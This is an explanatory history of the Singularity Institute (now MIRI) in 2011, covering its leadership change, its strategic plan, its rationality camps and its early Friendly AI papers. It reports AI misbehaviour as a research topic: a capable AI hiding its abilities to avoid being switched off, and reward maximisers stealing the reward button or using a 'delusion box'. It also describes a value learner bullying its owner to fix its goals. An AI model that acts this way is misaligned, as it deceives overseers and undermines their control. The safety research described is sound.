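# The Singularity Institute in 2011: a new executive director and a first strategic plan

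## How Luke Muehlhauser came to run the institute, and its 2011 strategic plan

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small US charity that studied the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people and looked for ways to make such AI safe. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in early 2013, and most of its older web pages now use that name. In 2011 the institute published its first strategic plan and appointed a new executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, who had arrived that April as an unpaid visitor.

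### The institute and its ideas

The institute's central concern was what it called an intelligence explosion. Michael Vassar, its president in 2011, described the idea in the letter that opens the institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011). Machines overtake people in new fields every year, he wrote, and once they overtake people at designing AI, they can apply that skill to themselves. He thought this could quickly lead to vastly more intelligent agents. Muehlhauser and Helm warned in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that people might be unable to stop such a system from reaching its goals, so a difference between its goals and human goals could be disastrous.

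In an interview that MIRI (2011) published that September, Muehlhauser gave the example of programmers telling a very powerful AI to maximise pleasure. Without malfunctioning, the AI might turn most of the Earth's resources into computing machinery, killing everyone, and then fill the solar system with small digital minds that repeat the single most pleasurable experience possible. Muehlhauser also doubted that people could simply switch a dangerous AI off. A capable enough system would hide its abilities until it was too late, and even if one team switched its AI off in time, other teams would be only months or a few years behind.

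"Friendly AI" was the institute's name for a very capable AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way as it changes itself. The institute did not expect rules added on top of an AI's goals, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, to hold for long against a much more intelligent system, so the goals themselves would have to match what people want. But people sometimes have desires they wish they didn't have. Muehlhauser wanted to eat salty food all day and wished he did not, so an AI that took its goals directly from his desires would serve him badly. He favoured working out what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. The goals would also have to stay fixed while the AI rewrote its own source code, including the part that makes its decisions, and the standard theories of rational choice do not cover such an agent. Muehlhauser regarded most of these problems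 as mathematics and philosophy, which is why the institute had written no AI software and mainly wanted to hire mathematicians.

The institute also ran LessWrong, a web forum about forming truer beliefs and making better decisions. Its first content was hundreds of articles that Yudkowsky had written for an earlier blog, hoping to build a community that could think clearly about problems as hard as Friendly AI. By August 2011 the forum had over 100,000 visitors a month and local groups in more than two dozen places. Much of the institute's money and staff came from the LessWrong community.

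In early 2011, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell asked what everyone at the institute was doing. His interview notes (Karnofsky, 2011) list four full-time employees: Vassar, Yudkowsky, the researcher Anna Salamon and the chief operating officer, Amy Willey. Vassar was planning a panel of recognised experts to interpret research on confusing popular topics such as nutrition. Yudkowsky was turning the LessWrong articles into two books. Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into academic publications, and Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk were preparing work for a conference on general AI. Jasen Murray ran the Visiting Fellows program, which gave people room and board while they worked with the institute for some months.

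Karnofsky accepted much of the institute's case, including that an AI with the wrong goals could end humanity, but was "a pretty long way from sold" on the team and its approach. He saw few cases where it had succeeded at something many people attempt and few manage. The institute answered that it had often changed direction. Yudkowsky, for instance, had started a new programming language and then decided it was the wrong problem to solve. That explanation is fair, but it also means the institute had no settled plan.

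### From forum writer to executive director

Muehlhauser had studied psychology at university and then taught himself one field after another. He grew up an enthusiastic evangelical Christian and lost his faith after reading about the historical Jesus, science and philosophy. Having been so confident and so wrong, he began to study how people mislead themselves. He wrote on LessWrong as "lukeprog" and quickly earned more than 10,000 points from readers' votes, which brought him to the institute's attention. He was living in Los Angeles and assumed he was not special enough even for an unpaid fellowship, until Louie Helm, a former Visiting Fellow, called him on Skype and talked him into applying.

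Muehlhauser moved to the Bay Area in April 2011. Over the next few months he helped run and teach two summer camps on rationality, wrote an introductory FAQ and a website on the intelligence explosion, and led the writing of the strategic plan. In August Yudkowsky asked the forum's readers to fund a full-time post for him. Yudkowsky wrote in *Help Fund Lukeprog at SIAI* (2011) that the institute badly needed "someone who is not me who can write cognitive-science-based material". Donors were to write "Luke" on their cheques. One reader gave $10,000 and another pledged $1,000 a month, while others asked for proof that the camp Muehlhauser had just helped run had been as successful as its organisers reported.

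The board hired Muehlhauser as a research fellow and Helm as director of development on 1 September. Both had already done a good deal of volunteer work for the institute, which usually hired only people who had. Muehlhauser's next step was more unusual. After two months as a researcher, he announced on LessWrong that the institute had made him executive director that day (the post is time-stamped 7 November, UTC).

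Much of the staff changed in the same half year. Murray resigned at the end of the summer to pursue a business opportunity. Shulman joined the payroll as a researcher shortly before Muehlhauser did. Vassar stopped running the institute day to day so that he could help start a personalised medicine company. He kept the title of president but gave up his salary. In a belated letter of thanks in MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Muehlhauser credited Vassar with nearly doubling the budget between 2009 and 2011 and with building the local communities in New York and the Bay Area that several staff members came from. Vassar was still a board member at that time.

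Within hours of his appointment, Muehlhauser invited questions from the forum, and two of those he chose to answer were about the upheaval. One user asked whether the instability was a reason for concern. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, posted on 10 December 2011, Muehlhauser went through the departures and arrivals, said he was excited by the shape the organisation was taking, and conceded that the research team "took a hit" when he left it. He then asked viewers who could write papers to get in touch. His answer did not really settle whether more departures were likely.

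Another user asked whether it would look bad to have a recent intern in charge. Muehlhauser was not worried. He thought the odd part was how quickly he had risen, nine months from first contact to the top job, and he presented that speed as a merit of a place where nobody had to "pay your dues". Someone else had wondered why a good writer would want to manage at all, because the job would leave him less time to read and think. It evidently did, since he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in *High impact interview 1* that he had worked an average of 61 hours a week since September. By then, a typical week included managing staff and more than 80 projects.

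### What the plan contained

The plan was one of Muehlhauser's first projects as a Visiting Fellow. He read up on how to write one, found similar organisations' plans, met every member of staff, and redrafted the plan until they could all support it. This took more than 100 hours of his time and dozens of hours of other people's, with Helm as his main collaborator. The board ratified the plan, and the institute published it on 26 August 2011. Neither of its two main writers had a paid job there until six days later.

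The 2011 strategic plan has three strategies. For research, the institute would first clarify which problems in Friendly AI theory were open. It would then visit universities, build relationships with professors and attend programming and mathematics contests to find people who could solve these problems. It would also take on more researchers, both salaried and unsalaried, and estimate the size of the risk from AI using detailed models of how an intelligence explosion could happen.

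The strategy for gathering people and money is the longest. The institute would keep running its annual public conference, the Singularity Summit, find corporate sponsors for it and hold it abroad if that could cover its costs. It would recruit supporters through LessWrong, use the forum to solve problems collectively and supply local groups with materials. Other steps included academic publications for a wider audience, closer ties with humanists and with people trying to give to charity as effectively as possible, a better website, grant applications, Yudkowsky's books and more regular contact with donors.

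The remaining strategy was to repair the organisation. The institute would encourage a new body to take over rationality training. It would also adopt the guidelines of Charity Navigator, a US service that rates charities, and arrange lines of credit so that it could meet payroll and rent venues without recurring cash shortages. Staff would get job descriptions, goals with dates and work logs that the board could read, and the institute would advertise its vacancies. The charity was in its eleventh year and still had to write these things down, which suggests that it had been run informally until then. Muehlhauser later wrote that it had been in "pretty bad shape" when he and Helm arrived.

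For 2011 and 2012 the institute named four priorities:

- public-facing research, which would serve the mission directly and also make the institute more credible to donors and researchers
- outreach, education and fundraising
- better organisational effectiveness
- the Singularity Summit

The institute's other plans depended on funding. If funding held steady, it would expand the Summit and the volunteer program, redesign its website, and add four to eight more unpaid research associates. Progress on its main subject would depend on volunteers and on Yudkowsky, who would return to Friendly AI after finishing his two books. If yearly funding rose by $500,000 and stayed at that level, the institute would also hire two full-time researchers, run a two-week summer program for students with top results in mathematics or computing contests, offer large cash prizes for solving important problems,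 host professors on sabbatical, and hold workshops.

The plan's main weakness is that hardly anything in it has a date or a measure of success. Muehlhauser acknowledged a year later that it gave no timeline. He remembered hoping to do most of it by the end of 2012, but also knowing that the list was longer than the institute could manage.

### How readers received it

Most replies to the forum announcement, *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), were warm. One reader had given $500 in January but decided not to give again after the "disappointing interviews with GiveWell". The plan, particularly its steps on transparency and efficiency, changed that reader's mind, and the reader gave another $500.

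One reader asked why the institute was keeping the Summit if it was spinning off rationality training to concentrate on Friendly AI. The reader also suspected, while calling the thought slightly uncharitable, that the training had opponents inside the institute, unlike the conference. Other users defended the choice. One argued that donors expected their money to go to AI and related work, including the Summit, and that tying rationality to talk of a singularity would harm the reputation of rationality. Another pointed out that training could grow into a self-supporting program in every major city and take up all the institute's attention in the process. Muehlhauser answered only that the institute might part with the Summit too at some point, and that the training had the higher priority.

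The questioner was not satisfied, with some reason. The plan did not make clear why the Summit fitted the new focus and the rationality work did not, and pointing this out was not a request to drop the Summit. The plan does give grounds for the Summit (it spread the message, raised funds and sometimes attracted researchers), but LessWrong, the main part of the rationality work, did much the same. The question soon became moot, because a buyer approached the institute about the Summit late in 2011 and the institute sold the conference a year later.

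The same reader doubted the cash prizes, arguing that mathematically minded people care more about a good open problem than about money. The expensive part, the reader said, is stating the problem precisely, so the institute should do that first, on its existing budget. Muehlhauser replied that he was already working on that statement with Yudkowsky and others. Another commenter thought this would be by far the hardest part. Someone else urged the institute to debate its best-informed critics in public, including Karnofsky and the economist Robin Hanson. The reply was that a series of papers would address many of the objections, and that answering every critic would distract the institute from its main work.

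### Running the organisation

Muehlhauser moved fastest on openness. A second round of answers to readers and the first monthly report followed the video in January 2012. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012) opens with a complaint he said he often heard from people who admired the institute but had no idea what it was doing. He agreed that the institute had communicated badly. The monthly reports continued until July 2012, when a newsletter replaced them and MIRI (2012) announced a new website.

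The December report records several organizational changes. Helm finished a donor database that imported payments automatically, and Michael Anissimov, the media director, wrote personal thank-you notes to hundreds of past donors. The institute began improving its bookkeeping and training a new treasurer, Jesse Liptrap, so that somebody outside the staff would watch the finances. Tomer Kagan, the head of the software company Quixey, joined the board. These were real improvements on having only insiders look at the books, though Muehlhauser introduced Liptrap as a long-time donor and friend of the institute, and Kagan as a good friend.

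The openness had limits. When forum users asked for the minutes of board meetings, one answer was that publishing them would force the institute either to spend a lot of time explaining each decision or to face criticism for decisions that only looked arbitrary. A user replied that the institute was overestimating the difficulty. The user argued that open discussion of decision theory on LessWrong had produced progress and even some of the institute's research associates, so open discussion of strategy might do the same.

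On LessWrong in July 2012, Muehlhauser compared the whole plan with its results, and MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) summarised the comparison for supporters. The nine promises from Charity Navigator's guidelines are the easiest to check because most of them involve publishing a document. The table compares his account with what the institute has since posted on MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page.

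| Promise of August 2011 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Publish Form 990s (US charities' yearly financial returns) and similar documents | Done by July 2012; the page came to hold the returns for every year from 2000 |
| Grow to five independent board members | Dropped; Muehlhauser had decided that a small board works better |
| Publish audited accounts | Not done by July 2012; audits start with the year 2016 |
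| Conflict-of-interest policy | Done by July 2012 |
| Whistleblower policy | Done by July 2012 |
| Records retention policy | In preparation in July 2012; online later |
| Policy on senior officers' pay | Done by July 2012 |
| Privacy policy | Done by July 2012 |
| List board members on the website | Done by July 2012 |

Six of the nine were therefore in place within a year, and a seventh came later. The audit took much longer. In 2012 Muehlhauser was still interviewing bookkeepers, because the internal records needed tidying before an accountant could audit them. The page offers an independent accountant's review of MIRI for 2012 to 2015, which is a lighter check than an audit, and full auditor's reports only for 2016 onwards. It lists neither for 2011, the year of the plan, so outsiders have the Form 990 and the institute's own figures for that year.

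The institute kept most of its other internal promises. By July 2012 it had its lines of credit, had moved a large part of its reserves into a savings account with better interest, kept staff work logs and advertised its vacancies. An orientation for new staff was still in preparation. Muehlhauser decided against written job descriptions because roles in so small an organisation changed too quickly. The new training organisation had also been set up, as the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). He described all this reform as his greatest challenge and as awkward to fund, because it takes time and money and donors find it dull. The newsletter has "check" beside each of the four priorities, followed by an admission that the institute was "a bit behind" where he had hoped, largely because launching CFAR had taken so much effort.

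### The priorities that replaced the plan

The institute later marked its announcement of the plan, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (MIRI, 2011), as obsolete and directed readers to an April 2013 statement. In that statement, MIRI (2013) judged the short-term goals of 2011 "largely accomplished" and narrowed its work from research, rationality training and the Summit to research alone. It made this decision after dozens of hours of planning between January and March, with advice from more than 20 people outside the institute.

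The institute stopped prioritising public outreach because more of it might not achieve much, and because research centres at Oxford and Cambridge, whose prestige it could not match, had begun to speak on the same subject. Within research, it prioritised mathematics. It distinguished Friendly AI problems that nobody yet knew how to state clearly, such as how to extrapolate human values, from those already precise enough to count as mathematics. One of the precise problems was the "Löbian obstacle", a difficulty from mathematical logic that arises when an AI tries to prove that a modified version of itself will be safe.

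The argument for mathematics was largely practical. Few people could do good strategic or philosophical work on AI risk, so more funding did not easily produce more of it, and academics often rejected its starting assumptions. A mathematician could work on a well-stated problem without sharing the institute's worries. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, read and commented on a draft result within hours of the institute posting it. The institute planned several small workshops at about $5,000 each, which it preferred to new hires as a cheap way to learn how to produce such research. The first, with four participants in November 2012, had already led to a new form of probabilistic logic.

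This is very different from the 2011 plan, which devoted two of its four priorities to outreach and the Summit. It is close to what the forum reader had asked for when questioning the cash prizes, which was to state the problems precisely and then show them to mathematicians. Muehlhauser estimated in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that the change produced roughly as much public Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all earlier years combined.

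Muehlhauser left in 2015 for the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He leads its grants on AI governance and international policy, according to Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser*. The institute now puts public communication and policy ahead of technical research. Its president in October 2026 was Nate Soares, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the institute's view that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would probably cause human extinction.

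## The Rationality Minicamp and Rationality Boot Camp of summer 2011

In the summer of 2011 the institute ran two residential rationality courses in Berkeley, California, a one-week Minicamp and a Boot Camp of nine or ten weeks. Tuition, room and board were free at both. The courses were its most ambitious attempt yet at rationality training, and they had just ended when it published its plan to hand such training to a new organisation.

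### Why an AI charity taught reasoning

Muehlhauser argued that people would have to reason well before an intelligence explosion began. People usually learn to control a technology by getting it wrong a few times, but the first serious mistake with a self-improving AI might leave no chance to try again. In *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*, he divided the skill of reasoning well into a normative part, which covers laws of thought and action such as logic and probability theory, and a descriptive part, which covers the psychology of how people actually think and where they go wrong.

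The institute also needed people. Salamon wrote in *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011) that reducing the risk would take researchers, funders and others with influence, all of them "more rational, effective people". Readers of LessWrong, including Muehlhauser, had already become donors and recruits. Muehlhauser later argued in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) that the institute found such people through unusual projects better than a university could.

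One reader of Salamon's announcement expected people who benefited from the camp to be far more likely to donate for the rest of their lives. Another suggested that the institute measure this, but was unsure that the camp would break even. Not everyone was comfortable with running a course to raise donations. The argument about trial runs is a good reason to train the people who will build or regulate advanced AI, but a much weaker reason to teach forum readers about clothes and body language, as both camps did. The case for the camps therefore rested largely on recruitment.

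### The two camps

Jasen Murray, who ran the Visiting Fellows program, announced the longer course first, in *Rationality Boot Camp* (2011). It had ten places, and the institute would pay for airfare, room and board. Murray planned ten weeks, from the first week of June to mid-August, but Yudkowsky's appeal for funds that August called it a nine-week course. The dates fit either figure. Six days a week, participants would meditate, cook, attend lectures, practise in groups and exercise together. They would learn to draw, to help them notice details they usually missed, and try "Rejection Therapy", making requests they expected others to refuse.

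Murray also promised A/B tests, in which different participants would do different exercises to show which worked best. With ten people, each test would compare two groups of five, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

Many forum readers liked the idea but questioned the length. One calculated that at the pace of US Army basic training the course would take 660 hours, or about one and a half college courses' worth of class time every week. This reader advised starting with a single week, arguing that working complex systems grow out of working simple ones. Others said that few people with careers could leave for ten weeks, so the course would mostly attract students and the unemployed.

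The Minicamp met some of these objections, partly by luck. The institute's rental of premises for the Boot Camp included a free week at the start, which Salamon used for a short course from 28 May to 4 June. She organised it with Muehlhauser, and the announcement listed Divia Melwani as the third instructor. The institute received 112 applications for just over 20 places, and Salamon later said that 25 people were admitted. Participants paid for their own travel unless they won a scholarship.

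The timetable had two three-hour sessions a day, sixteen in all. Eight were on rationality, five on social effectiveness and three on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Between sessions, participants shared meals, got career advice, and played soccer or poker or sang karaoke. Muehlhauser taught the social sessions and promised not to repeat the myth that words carry only 7% of what a speaker communicates. The Boot Camp started within days of the Minicamp's end, which left little time to apply lessons from the shorter course.

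A Boot Camp participant described the opening sessions in a blog post, *The first four days* (2011). Murray taught meditation for about an hour, and the group was to meditate for half an hour every day after that. For Rejection Therapy, the participant asked strangers to swap T-shirts and asked for free ice cream in at least three shops. The participant found the exercise fun but doubted it was useful.

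Salamon's sessions used trivia cards with questions nobody could be expected to answer. In one game, everybody guessed privately, heard the others' guesses and reasons, guessed again and then checked the answer, to learn how it feels to change one's mind by the right amount. The participant adjusted too little and thought others had adjusted too much, but the group kept no proper records. In another game, pairs defended their guesses in a heated debate to learn what rationalising feels like. The participant and a partner found this impossible because neither could pretend to care about something they could look up in seconds. A Minicamp attendee made much the same complaint about the exercise there.

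After four days the participant was enjoying the company and expected to benefit from it, but was not convinced by the curriculum. Salamon replied in the comments that it helps to try a technique wholeheartedly and judge it later, because people who keep wondering whether an exercise is silly find it harder to change how they think. This is sensible advice for a student but less helpful for an experiment, and Salamon said in the same comment that the institute was running the Boot Camp mostly to learn how to run such programs.

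### An exercise: the value of information

Many Minicamp participants liked a session on calculating the "value of information", which helps in deciding whether to find something out before making a choice. One works out the expected result of the best choice available now and the expected result of choosing after learning the answer. The difference is the most that the answer is worth.

A question from the discussion of the following year's camps is a good example, though the odds and some of the prices are invented. A weekend camp cost $650, and the organisers guessed that they would charge about half that to somebody who slept elsewhere. If a hostel costs $125 for the four nights, it saves $200. However, one reader had stayed in a hostel with beds so bad that sleep was almost impossible. Suppose that the chance of such a bed is 25% and that a tired participant would lose $600 worth of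 learning.

| Choice | Good bed (75%) | Bad bed (25%) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep at the camp | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Book the hostel without checking | +$200 | −$400 | $50 |
| Check reviews, then choose | +$200 | $0 | $150 |

Without more information, the hostel is the better choice by $50. If reviews reliably show whether the bed is good, checking them raises the expected gain to $150, so the information is worth $100. If reading them takes half an hour, which the participant values at $20, the net gain is $80. But if a bad bed cost only $150 worth of learning, the hostel would be the better choice either way, and the reviews would be worth nothing because they could not change the decision. The session also trained people to ask how much a problem costs, how long it lasts and how often it happens.

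### What the participants reported

On the last day of the Minicamp, participants filled in an anonymous survey with answers from 0 to 10. The institute asked them to be accurate rather than positive, and later published most of the results in *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012). When asked whether they were glad they had come, participants gave a median answer of 10 (mean 9.3). For "will your life go significantly differently because you came to mini-camp?" the median was 7.5 (mean 6.9). Salamon said this result surprised her most.

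| Skill | Has it improved? Median (mean) | Are you more motivated? Median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic rationality (forming accurate beliefs) | 7 (6.9) | 8.5 (8.1) |
| Changing one's own emotions and dispositions | 7 (6.3) | 9 (8.3) |
| Social skills | 7.5 (7.2) | 8 (7.7) |

For all three skills, participants reported a bigger gain in motivation than in ability. That fits Salamon's statement in the announcement that a week was too short to learn rationality but long enough to get started. It also means the survey is mostly evidence of how enthusiastic participants were on the last day of an enjoyable week.

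For a better test, the institute had participants and a comparison group complete a long survey on income, happiness, anxiety and relationships, and planned to repeat it a year later. The comparison group were applicants who had passed the first round of selection but not the last. A forum user objected that the institute had picked the people it thought most promising, whose qualities would affect the next year far more than one week of training could. Salamon agreed that this weakened the test. The staff had discussed admitting people at random but wanted the 25 strongest applicants the first time. They did record which rejected applicants had come closest to admission, to check whether those people resembled the participants or the rest of the comparison group.

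The institute does not appear to have published the results. In spring 2012 Yudkowsky told the forum that a participant had volunteered to carry out the follow-up. He then corrected himself, saying that the volunteer was following up the Boot Camp and that the Minicamp's follow-up was waiting for the institute to hire an executive assistant. More recent programs have the same gap. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* examined 17 of them and found that none had published results for a comparison group, although all of them turned away most applicants and had their contact details.

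### Was the Minicamp a success?

The institute was already calling the Minicamp a success in the summer of 2011, and one forum user asked several times for evidence before getting an answer. When Salamon posted the survey figures, other users questioned what they measured. Nobody had tested the participants' reasoning before and after the camp. A former Visiting Fellow recalled feeling transformed at the end of the fellowship, but most of the effects faded within months. Another user said that the median of any 0-to-10 rating is almost always around 7. The organisers had also noticed that the feedback forms at their weekly sessions hardly varied with how much people seemed to enjoy the sessions.

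The most awkward question was whether a Christian retreat could produce the same evidence. Academian, who had taught at the camp, tried to answer the doubts with probability theory in *Mini-camp was indeed awesome, and so was Luke (just add Bayes)*, asking readers whether success or failure better predicted the glowing testimonials. A commenter replied that this mixed up two claims. The commenter said the testimonials amply supported the claim that people enjoyed a well-run camp and left feeling motivated, but were weak evidence that it had measurable, lasting effects, because almost every self-help camp gets such testimonials.

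Glowing reviews are weak evidence that a camp works. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20% of such camps have lasting effects, and that 95% of the camps that work get glowing reviews, as do 85% of those that don't. Glowing reviews should then raise one's estimate that a camp works from 20% to only about 22%.

Academian replied that the Minicamp had affected his behaviour more than other gatherings he had attended, including Christian camps. Another participant who had been to religious retreats thought the Minicamp was more like a research summit, with open discussion and no appeals to guilt. This difference in method does not show that the results were better.

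Salamon's replies were more modest than the original claim. She said that by "success" she had meant something like a successful party or conference, and she did not claim that the camp had definitely produced exceptional reasoners. She added that better social skills and career plans take time to affect someone's income. Muehlhauser said that he had significant evidence of success but that the staff lacked the time to publish more of it. He also planned to show strangers photographs of participants before and after his fashion advice, without saying which was which. His critic replied, correctly as far as lasting effects were concerned, that if readers had to wait for the evidence, Muehlhauser could wait to announce the result.

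The institute became more open in 2012, when readers asked for negative comments and it posted the participants' answers to the survey's question about what had not worked. In the same discussion, one participant wrote that the camp had become disorganised towards the end and had left too little time for practice. Another could use the social training immediately but was still trying to turn the rationality sessions into better decisions. Others described large changes. A game developer at Valve had introduced meetings to make predictions before new features launched, and a mathematician who had taught some of the sessions went from about five hours of research a day to ten. These reports are more specific than a rating, but they may not be representative because people chose whether to write them.

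### From "Rationality Org" to the Center for Applied Rationality

In December 2011, the institute's internal name for the new training body was "Rationality Org". MIRI reported that teaching rationality and researching AI risk under one name confused people about what the institute did. Salamon and Yudkowsky did most of the planning, with some help from Muehlhauser, and tested versions of the core lessons on different groups. They hoped the new organisation would improve reasoning in general and bring in money for reducing existential risk.

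The institute repeated the Minicamp but not the Boot Camp, which Yudkowsky considered less successful. A Boot Camp participant blamed the selection of people who could spare a whole summer and the strain of living in a crowded house. The institute attributed the difference partly to some managers doing worse than others, which it did not want to discuss publicly. One reader pointed out that crowding and youth might explain why people enjoyed the Boot Camp less, but not why they would learn less from many more hours of teaching. Either they had learned less, which was a worrying sign about the lessons, or "success" mostly meant enjoyment.

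There were three camps in 2012, two of three days and one of eight. Salamon, Muehlhauser and Andrew Critch, who had all taught at the 2011 Minicamp, taught them with Yudkowsky, Julia Galef and Michael Smith. Existential risk was now an optional subject for individual meetings. The short camps cost $650 and the long one $1,500. The camps probably weren't a fundraiser, although these prices led some readers to suspect one. Lodging and meals cost about $115 a night, or $460 for the four nights of a short camp, which left $190 per person. With 25 participants that is $4,750, while about five staff worked on each camp for more than a month beforehand, most of them at $3,000 a month.

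The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) grew out of this work in 2012 and kept the short residential course and much of the material. Its announcement for 2013, *New applied rationality workshops (April, May, and July)*, offered four days near San Francisco for $3,900, six times the price of a short camp the year before, with a money-back guarantee. It also invited applicants from outside LessWrong. CFAR kept a similar format in later years; Sabien (2018), in *Center for Applied Rationality Workshop (2018)*, described its standard course as four and a half days long.

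In 2012 CFAR tried again to measure the effects, beginning a study with a comparison group and a follow-up after a year. It surveyed both participants and their friends so that the results would not depend on self-ratings alone. A member of the comparison group later complained that CFAR had not reported the data.

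## Research Associates, papers and the dispute over rigour

The camps brought the institute new people, but in 2011 it could pay very few of them to do research. It therefore began appointing outside researchers as unpaid Research Associates.

### The Research Associates program

The program was running by the start of August 2011. The institute helped associates with costs such as travel to conferences where they presented work relevant to its mission. A forum reader who asked whether this support let them do research full time was told that the institute lacked the money for that, but that the program gave it some extra research at almost no extra cost.

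Daniel Dewey was one of the associates. The institute noticed others through LessWrong discussions of decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. A later announcement added three more. MIRI had seven associates at the end of December, according to its *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (2011). By July 2012, it had recruited several more, along with about a dozen "remote researchers".

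The associates were volunteers, and their output was uneven. For December 2011, MIRI credited them with some of its unpublished research and a forum post on "updateless" decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy for all situations in advance. Dewey also prepared a template for the institute's papers, but his main contribution was a conference paper from that summer.

### What the institute wrote in 2011

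In its year-end appeal, the institute said it had written three chapters for an academic book, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, and four other research papers. Much of this work was still unpublished.

| Work | Authors | State at the end of 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| "Learning What to Value" | Dewey | Published in conference proceedings |
| A paper in the same proceedings | Yudkowsky | Published |
| "Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems" | Peter de Blanc | Online since May |
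| Intelligence explosion FAQ and two introductory websites | Mainly Muehlhauser | Online |
| "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" | Muehlhauser and Salamon | Draft |
| "The Singularity and Machine Ethics" (later "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics") | Muehlhauser and Helm | Draft |
| "Arms Races and Intelligence Explosions" | Shulman and Stuart Armstrong | Draft |
| "How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?" | Shulman and Nick Bostrom | Draft |
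| "Open Problems in Friendly Artificial Intelligence" | Muehlhauser | Begun |

Armstrong and Bostrom worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The proceedings came from a conference on general AI held that August in Mountain View, California. The organisers accepted 54 of 103 submissions. Dewey's paper fills six pages of the volume, which also includes Yudkowsky (2011).

### Dewey's value learner

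Reinforcement learning builds an agent that tries to maximise a numerical reward it receives as it acts. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that maximising reward is the wrong goal for a very intelligent machine. People intend the reward to stand for something else, such as a clean house, but the machine pursues only the reward, so it will tamper with the signal if that yields more reward than cleaning.

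Dewey's alternative starts from a set of possible utility functions, which are rules that give each possible course of events a score. The agent does not know which function is the right one. It has a probability for each, and this probability depends on what the agent has seen and done. It then chooses the action *a* with the highest value:

value(*a*) = Σ*ₕ* P(*h* | *a*) × [ Σ*ᵤ* P(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*) ]

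Here *h* is a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and P(*h* | *a*) is the probability of that history if the agent takes action *a*, given everything that has happened so far. The bracketed term is the average score that the candidate functions give *h*, weighted by each function's probability given *h*. For a reward maximiser, the total reward received in *h* replaces the bracketed term.

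Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gardening robot assigns a 60% probability to its owner wanting the hedge cut (function A) and a 40% probability to the owner wanting it left for nesting birds (function B). The owner has a button that sends the robot a reward of 10 for doing the right thing. The robot could also steal the button and send itself 100. If the robot asks the owner first, it loses one point for the delay.

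| Action | Score under A | Score under B | Expected utility | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the hedge | 10 | −20 | −2 | 6 |
| Leave the hedge | 0 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Ask, then do what the owner wants | 9 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Steal the button, leave the hedge | 0 | 5 | 2 | 100 |

A reward maximiser steals the button, but a value learner asks the owner, because neither of its two possible utility functions gives points for rewards. It also asks because the formula uses the probabilities the robot will have at the end of each history. If the robot scored every future with today's 60–40 odds, the owner's answer would change nothing, and the robot would leave the hedge alone without asking. *Value learners & wireheading* makes the same point about a sandwich-delivery drone, which has to judge its actions by the utility function it will have afterwards.

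The weak point is P(*U* | *h*), the rule for what counts as evidence. If the designers tell the robot that whatever the owner says settles the matter, the robot could bully the owner into saying "cut". That would make function A certain and earn the robot 9 points, two more than it would by asking honestly. Under a proper probability, an answer that the robot can produce at will carries no information, so the odds should stay at 60–40, and bullying the owner and then cutting the hedge would score −3. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studied agents that manipulate the process by which they acquire values, and found that the problem can be fully solved for agents with probabilities over utility functions.

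Even so, Dewey's abstract leaves it to the designers to write the rule for what counts as evidence. For human values, writing that rule is a large part of the original problem. One forum reader, who had worked on similar designs, thought value learners went further than his own work but brought back some of the difficulties of using rewards.

The idea lasted, though. The LessWrong encyclopedia entry *Value learning* traces the concept to Dewey's paper. *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning* later combined value learning with reinforcement learning by treating reward as evidence about a utility function. Theorists still study agents that score whole histories. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extended AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-seeking agent, to a wider class of utility functions.

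### The open problems

In his September interview with MIRI, Muehlhauser listed about a dozen open questions in Friendly AI theory. Many were about human values: how the brain stores them, how to extract consistent preferences from the brain, and whether everyone's values would converge if they knew more and reasoned better. The rest were about the design of agents, and papers written that year addressed two of them.

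One question was how to make an AI care about the outside world instead of its reward signal. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) responded to Dewey and to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who had imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations. Suppose the box gives a steady reward of 1, acting without it earns an average of 0.8, and the agent is 90% sure that the box exists. Using the box is then worth at least 0.9, while not using it is worth at most 0.82 (0.9 × 0.8, plus 0.1 × the maximum reward of 1), so the agent uses the box.

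Hibbard's answer was to have the agent first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from that model. Hibbard gave the family dogs as an example. They were out of sight and hearing as Hibbard wrote, but Hibbard believed they were resting in the kitchen and was content. Hibbard cared about the dogs themselves, so a false picture of happy dogs would not serve that motive. The designers must still describe what they care about well enough for the agent to find it in a model it has not yet learned. Hibbard showed that the method works in two simple examples but did not prove that it works for agents in general.

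The other question was what happens to an agent's goal when its model of the world changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gave the example of an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms, in which case the goal no longer refers to anything.

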